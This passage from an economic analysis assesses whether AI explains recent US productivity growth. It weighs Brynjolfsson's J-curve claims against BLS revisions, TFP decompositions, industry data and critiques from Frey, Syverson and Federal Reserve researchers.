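Productivity growth since the second quarter of 2023 has almost exactly matched the 1990s boom. But productivity was no higher that quarter than it had been two years earlier, so some of the later growth may have been catch-up. Counting from the essay's publication in mid-2021 understates growth, because the pandemic was still inflating productivity then. The fairest starting point is the end of 2019, before either distortion. Growth since then has averaged 2.2 percent a year, slightly closer to the boom's 2.8 percent than to the slowdown's 1.3 percent.

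Productivity growth was fastest in late 2023 and 2024 and has since slowed to a little over 2 percent. In *Q1 2026*, Martin Fleming (2026) analyzed the first-quarter figures with a statistical filter that separates short swings from lasting changes. He put trend growth at 2.5 percent and wrote that it would rival 1997 to 2005 if it continued. Such filters are least reliable at the end of a series, because no later data show whether a change lasted. Year-over-year growth was 2.9 percent when Fleming wrote and 2.1 percent two quarters later.

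The essay's timing was also wrong, or at least early. It put the low point in mid-2021, but US productivity stagnated for the next two years. In an early 2026 article for the Financial Times, which McAfee quotes, Brynjolfsson wrote that the United States was "now transitioning out of this investment phase into a harvest phase", which put the turning point more than four years later than the essay had.

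The scenarios in "Machines of mind" have a better-defined starting date, because Baily, Brynjolfsson and Korinek published them in the second quarter of 2023. The index for that quarter, after revisions, was about 111.5, and it has risen 9.3 percent since then. The table compares this rise with what each scenario implies for the same three and a quarter years. It includes a slower version of "Level" because, in the report's revised text, the 18 percent gain could take two decades.

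| Path from Q2 2023 | Growth per year | Total rise by Q3 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 1.5% | 5.0% |
| "Level", with the gain spread over twenty years | 2.3% | 7.8% |
| Actual | 2.8% | 9.3% |
| "Level", with the gain spread over ten years | 3.2% | 10.8% |
| "Level+Growth" | 4.2% | 14.3% |

Productivity has clearly beaten the baseline and lies about midway between the slow and fast versions of "Level", well short of "Level+Growth". This is a good result for scenarios that the three economists called illustrative, especially since they expected delays in adoption. If AI's effects were only beginning, growth should have started below these average rates and then sped up.

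Total productivity growth has closely matched the report's scenarios, but its timing fits them less well, which makes the match slightly suspicious. Productivity grew fastest in the first eighteen months after the report, when few businesses had adopted generative AI, and more slowly as adoption spread.

### Other rich countries

The 2021 essay predicted an upturn in most OECD countries, not just the United States. The forecast has been less accurate for the other countries. In a December 2025 paper for the Productivity Institute, a British research body, Baily, Kane and colleagues write that growth has slowed globally and that the United States has outpaced many of its peers. They credit the US lead partly to American public and private research.

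A weak upturn abroad does not contradict the J-curve theory, since countries with less unmeasured software capital than the United States had less to gain from it. But it counts against the essay, which did not distinguish between countries in this way. Businesses in Europe and Japan can buy much the same AI software as American ones, so access to the technology has not been enough to produce a general boom.

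## Whether AI explains the faster growth

In February 2026, Brynjolfsson argued in a Financial Times essay, "The AI productivity take-off is finally visible", that AI's payoff had begun to appear in national statistics. He relied on two new figures, according to Ma (2026), in *One of Stanford’s original AI gurus says productivity liftoff has begun*. The Bureau of Labor Statistics had cut its count of jobs added in 2025 from 584,000 to 181,000, while GDP appeared to be growing at an annualized rate of 3.7 percent in the fourth quarter. If output was growing that fast with so few extra workers, each worker must have been producing more. Brynjolfsson estimated that productivity grew roughly 2.7 percent in 2025, nearly double the 1.4 percent average of the past decade.

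To connect this growth to AI, he cited his finding with Bharat Chandar and Ruyu Chen that hiring for junior roles had fallen roughly 16 percent in fields exposed to AI. He also described "a small cohort of power users" whose AI agents finish in hours what used to take weeks. Slashdot's *Where's The Evidence That AI Increases Productivity?* quotes his warning that productivity metrics are "famously volatile" and that it would take several more periods of growth to confirm the trend.

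The Decoder's *Stanford's Brynjolfsson sees AI boosting US productivity* notes that the drop in junior hiring could reflect the technology industry's earlier overhiring rather than AI. It also notes that Brynjolfsson co-founded Workhelix, a company that helps businesses adopt AI. He therefore has a commercial interest in concluding that AI is boosting productivity, though anyone can check his estimate against the official figures.

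### The 2025 figure after revision

The first official estimate of productivity growth in 2025, released on March 5, was 2.2 percent, Reuters reported. The bureau lowered it to 2.1 percent later that month, according to FloorDaily's *Labor Productivity Rose 1.8% in Q4 2025* (2026), and raised it to 2.3 percent in the annual revision in November. Part of the gap between these estimates and Brynjolfsson's 2.7 percent may come from the choice of dates. The estimates compare the average for 2025 with the average for 2024. Comparing only the fourth quarters of the two years gave 2.8 percent in the first release and 2.5 percent in the second.

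The 3.7 percent running estimate of GDP growth proved less accurate. In March the Bureau of Labor Statistics reported that nonfarm business output had risen at an annualized rate of only 1.5 percent in the fourth quarter. By November, the bureau put productivity growth in that quarter at 1.2 percent, one of the weaker recent readings.

Growth of 2.3 percent is still well above the 1.4 percent that Brynjolfsson used for comparison, which supports his claim that productivity had improved. But his claim that 2025 was the turning point is wrong, because productivity grew 3.2 percent in 2024 and an average of 2.2 percent a year from 2020 to 2024, almost the same as in 2025. The 1.4 percent figure made 2025 look like a sharp break because it was an average for the past decade, which included the slow years before the pandemic.

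### Timing and use

In *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy*, a November 2026 Federal Reserve staff paper, Carollo, Crane and colleagues concluded that AI's effect on national productivity growth appears small so far. They wrote that the recent pickup "likely reflects factors that predated the diffusion" of generative AI. They found that AI adoption was growing rapidly but that most firms used the technology lightly or not at all. But they think AI will probably have large and lasting effects on productivity.

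Estimates of AI use differ widely. Federal Reserve governor Michael Barr said in a speech that 17 percent of businesses had adopted AI as of December 2025 (Federal Reserve, 2026). An Economist article, republished by The Nightly as *AI productivity boom stalls despite GDP growth and rising generative AI adoption*, cited an estimate that 41 percent of American workers used generative AI at work in November 2025, up from 31 percent a year earlier. Both figures can be right, because some staff may use a chatbot at a business that has no official AI system. Barr noted evidence that some workers do this without telling their managers.

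The effect on productivity also depends on how much of their work people do with AI and how much it helps. Suppose that users apply it to a tenth of their working hours and get 15 percent more done in those hours, the average gain in Brynjolfsson's call center study. The 10 percent of workers who started using AI during the year would then have added:

0.10 × 0.10 × 0.15 = 0.0015, or 0.15 percentage points

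That is about twice the yearly gain in Acemoglu's forecast, but only about a fifth of the 0.7-point improvement in productivity growth since the 2010s. If new users applied AI to a third of their hours, the contribution would be 0.5 points, most of the improvement. Existing users may also have begun to use AI more. The dispute is therefore largely about how intensively people use AI, which is harder to measure than adoption.

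*AI, Productivity, and Work* (Baslandze, Edwards and colleagues, 2026) reports from a survey of executives that adoption was "already widespread but shallow". This favors the lower estimate, at least for typical firms. A few firms could still matter if they are large. If firms with average productivity that account for 1 percent of the economy's hours doubled their output per hour, national productivity would rise 1 percent. Brynjolfsson did not estimate what share of the economy his power users represent.

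Syverson, one of Brynjolfsson's co-authors on the J-curve, also thinks the timing counts against AI as the sole initial cause. In an August 2026 paper for the Economic Innovation Group, a US policy organization, he dated the start of the faster growth to mid-2022, before ChatGPT was released and while investment in AI was still small relative to the economy. People had begun to change jobs and start businesses more often during the pandemic, which he noted fit the timing better. But AI could have begun to contribute later, and he thinks it becomes a more plausible cause the longer the faster growth lasts.

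The Economist suggested two other causes. Tighter immigration policy had removed workers from low-productivity sectors such as farming and construction, and temporary employment had fallen sharply. Both changes can raise average productivity, as restaurant closures did in 2020. However, the headline productivity figure excludes farms, so fewer farm workers cannot directly explain its rise. The immigration policy of 2025 also cannot explain growth that began in 2022 or 2023.

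Daniel Rock, another co-author on the J-curve and a co-founder of Workhelix, explains the timing differently. In *AI-driven Productivity Growth Is Here. And It's Just Getting Started*, McAfee reports Rock telling him that the AI now visible in the statistics is probably the machine learning of the 2010s. Rock considers generative AI too new to show up in them. The Federal Reserve paper does not rule this out, because it is mainly about generative AI. Rock's explanation also fits the 2021 essay, which relied on the older technology. But it needs evidence that firms that adopted machine learning early became more productive around 2022, and McAfee gives none. If Rock is right, there is also less reason to treat the current pickup as a return on the much larger recent investment in generative AI.

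### Efficiency or more capital

If using AI makes firms more efficient, TFP should rise. In the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Total factor productivity, 2025* (2026), growth in TFP slows in both 2024 and 2025. The release divides labor productivity growth in the private nonfarm business sector as follows:

| Source of growth, in percentage points | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| TFP | 1.5 | 0.8 |
| Capital deepening | 1.1 | 0.9 |
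| Labor composition | 0.3 | 0.4 |
| Labor productivity growth | 3.0 | 2.2 |

(The parts do not add up exactly because of rounding.)

TFP accounts for most of the slowdown in 2025, the year in which Brynjolfsson thought the harvest had begun. The longer record fits his predictions better, since TFP grew 1.0 percent a year from 2019 to 2025, compared with 0.6 percent from 2007 to 2019. That 0.4-point increase is more than half of the increase in labor productivity growth, so capital deepening alone does not explain the faster growth. The 2025 TFP figure is preliminary. It came out in March, before the November revision raised labor productivity growth, so the bureau may still raise it a little.

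In *AI Productivity Growth Won't Match the Computer Revolution* (2026), Oxford economist Carl Benedikt Frey used the Federal Reserve Bank of San Francisco's utilization-adjusted TFP series to argue against an AI boom. He reported that the adjusted measure had grown just 0.2 percent over the year to the fourth quarter of 2025. If that estimate is right, firms' underlying efficiency barely rose that year.

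Frey overstated the contrast, however. He compared 0.2 percent growth in the adjusted series with 1.8 percent growth in headline labor productivity. He called the adjusted series labor productivity too, although he linked to the San Francisco Fed's TFP page. Labor productivity normally grows faster than TFP, even when utilization doesn't change, because it includes capital deepening and labor composition, which together added about 1.3 points in 2025. The 1.8 percent was also an annualized rate for a single quarter, while the 0.2 percent covered a full year. The adjusted figure still provides little evidence of a boom, but economists have to estimate utilization indirectly, and one year of such a series can be misleading.

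Frey's main argument is about the future. He thinks AI automates something fundamentally different from what the personal computer and the internet did, and creates a bottleneck that those tools largely avoided. A bottleneck limits the gains from speeding up other work. If a job takes ten hours and AI can speed up only six of them, tripling the speed of that part cuts the total to six hours. Even if AI did that part instantly, the other four hours would remain, so output per hour could rise to at most two and a half times its old level.

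A bottleneck could explain why large gains in particular tasks have not produced similar gains for whole firms or the economy. Lichtenberg (2026) reports in *Goldman finds ‘no meaningful relationship between AI and productivity’* that Goldman Sachs analysts measured gains of about 30 percent in two specific uses of AI but saw no meaningful relationship between AI and productivity across the economy. Brynjolfsson's theory of implementation lags predicts the same pattern at first. If he is right, the gap between task-level and economy-wide gains should narrow as firms reorganize, while a lasting bottleneck would keep it from narrowing.

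### Building data centers and using AI

The Decoder also objected to the essay on the grounds that spending on AI infrastructure, rather than gains from using AI, could be driving the GDP growth that Brynjolfsson cited. This objection is stronger against a claim about GDP than against one about productivity. Building a data center adds both output and hours of work. If those hours produce about as much as the average hour elsewhere, national productivity does not change. Imported equipment adds nothing directly to GDP, because statisticians subtract imports from spending. If companies spend $100 billion on servers and import $70 billion worth, only $30 billion counts toward US GDP.

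Construction can still raise measured productivity by shifting work toward businesses with high output per hour, or by making suppliers run existing factories harder. The second effect would raise ordinary TFP but not utilization-adjusted TFP, and it would fade when the construction boom ended.

After a data center opens, its servers can raise labor productivity through capital deepening, an increase in capital per hour worked. But the bureau's figures show no surge in capital deepening through 2025. Capital input grew 2.7 percent that year, about the same as in the previous four years. Information processing equipment, which includes computers, added 0.3 percentage points to capital growth in 2024, less than in either of the two years before. Capital deepening contributed less to productivity growth in 2025 because hours worked increased.

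The effect of using AI should appear mainly among the businesses that buy it. A law firm that handles more cases with the same staff and office space raises TFP in legal services, no matter who built the data center. Evidence for Brynjolfsson's explanation would have to show productivity improving most in the industries that use AI, not just in those that supply it.

### Evidence from industries

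Output per worker in the information sector rose 13.7 percent between the second quarters of 2025 and 2026, compared with 2.2 percent for the whole economy, according to the St. Louis Fed's FRED Blog post *Early signs of AI-driven productivity growth in the information sector?* (2026). The sector includes publishing, broadcasting, telecommunications and data centers. Its output per worker had already been growing 7.7 percent a year since 2010, so only the extra 6 percentage points could be a new effect of AI.

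Even this small sector could make a noticeable difference to the national figure. The blog's data imply that an information worker produced about four times the national average in early 2024. With 1.8 percent of employment, the sector therefore produced about 7 percent of output, and its extra growth would have added at most:

0.07 × 6 = 0.4 percentage points

The true contribution is probably smaller, because inflation-adjusted dollars exaggerate the size of a sector whose prices have fallen relative to others, but it is still too large to dismiss. However, the sector sells AI as well as using it heavily, and data centers produce a lot with few employees. Higher output per worker could therefore come from programmers getting more done with AI or from companies renting out more servers. Longer workweeks would also raise output per worker, because it counts workers instead of hours.

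Stephen Brown of the consultancy Capital Economics made a similar argument early in 2026, as Ma reported. Output in information and communication technology industries had risen in the third quarter of 2025 while employment fell. Brown accepted that earlier job cuts had probably reversed overhiring during the pandemic, but thought that continued cuts during a boom implied a large contribution from AI. The combination of rising output and falling employment is also consistent with a boom in AI sales that needs few extra staff.

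Syverson's comparison is more useful for separating users from suppliers because it covers the whole economy. For each sector, he multiplied average productivity growth by the sector's share of hours worked to get its contribution to national growth. He then subtracted the contribution for 2007 to 2019 from the one for 2019 to 2025. He compared this change with the share of the sector's companies that used AI in 2025, weighting companies by number of employees.

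Sectors that had adopted more AI tended to show larger improvements, but the relationship was weak enough to be due to chance. Retail was the main exception. It improved a lot despite low adoption, so something other than heavy use of AI can evidently produce a large improvement. Without retail, the correlation more than doubled and became much less likely to be due to chance, but Syverson warned that leaving it out meant "treading on thin statistical ice". Retail productivity rose a further 2.9 percent in 2025, faster than productivity in nonfarm business as a whole, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics.

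The comparison also has a timing problem, because Syverson measured AI use in 2025 but counted productivity growth from 2019 onward, including years before generative AI was available. Sectors such as information and finance may have become more productive through remote work or older software, then adopted AI sooner because they were already digital. Restricting the comparison to growth since 2023 would reduce this problem but leave fewer years to average out random swings.

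*Early Estimates of the Impact of AI Within BEA's Industry Economic Accounts* uses industry data from the Bureau of Economic Analysis (BEA). Its main model linked AI to higher productivity and lower use of inputs, but the results were less robust under different assumptions about when AI became widespread. The industry evidence makes it plausible that AI contributed to the national improvement, but does not show that AI caused most of it.

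### Could AI's effect be hidden?

Brynjolfsson's earlier work suggests two replies to the weak evidence. One is that firms are still building intangible capital, so measured TFP misses what they produce. The formula from the J-curve theory shows how much hidden investment this reply requires. Suppose that such investment is 1 percent of output, and that true TFP growth in 2025 was 1.5 percent, matching the measured rate for 2024. With measured TFP growth of 0.8 percent and capital growth of 2.7 percent, hidden investment would have had to grow by I percent:

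1.5 = 0.99 × 0.8 + 0.01 × (I − 2.7)

This gives growth of about 74 percent in one year. If hidden investment were 5 percent of output, it would have had to grow about 18 percent. Either is possible during an AI boom, but firms would have had to move many more staff hours into training and redesigning work. Surveys that track those hours could provide evidence against the reply. The finding that most firms use AI lightly already makes the reply less likely to be right, although a few large companies could account for much of the investment.

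This reply also conflicts with the Financial Times essay. If the harvest had begun in 2025, measured growth would overstate the true rate, so true TFP growth was probably below the already modest 0.8 percent. If hidden investment was still growing fast enough to mask large gains, the harvest had not begun. Some firms could be harvesting while others invest, but at any given time the national correction can only raise or lower the measured rate, not both. Syverson noted that official figures can understate productivity growth for more than a decade after a new technology arrives, so several more weak years would not settle the matter.

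The other reply is that AI improves knowledge work in ways that the statistics miss. "Machines of mind" calls this "silent productivity growth". If it is happening, people who do the work should notice larger gains than their firms' revenue shows. Baslandze and colleagues found such a gap in their survey, and Federal Reserve researchers attributed a similar one to "delayed output realizations", as Fortune (2026) reported. The same gap would appear if executives overestimated the benefits of their own investments.

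A better test would compare industries that use AI about equally but differ in how well their output is measured. If the reply is right, measured productivity should improve where statisticians can count output, such as calls answered or goods sold, and lag where they infer it from hours worked. Independent ratings of work before and after adoption could also show whether quality had risen. If well-measured industries showed no gain from heavy AI use, and raters saw no improvement in the others, the reply would fail.

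Even if it passed these tests, it would not explain the measured growth, because output missing from the figures cannot have made them rise. It could show that AI is more useful than the figures indicate, but not that AI caused the faster growth.

Brynjolfsson made a narrower claim in a 2026 interview, McKinsey's *Is the AI productivity story at a turning point?*. He saw "early signs" of returns in the national statistics and large effects at some companies, but said the change was "not widespread across the economy yet". He also called for better measures of output and methods that separate causes from correlations. The industry evidence is consistent with this more cautious claim.
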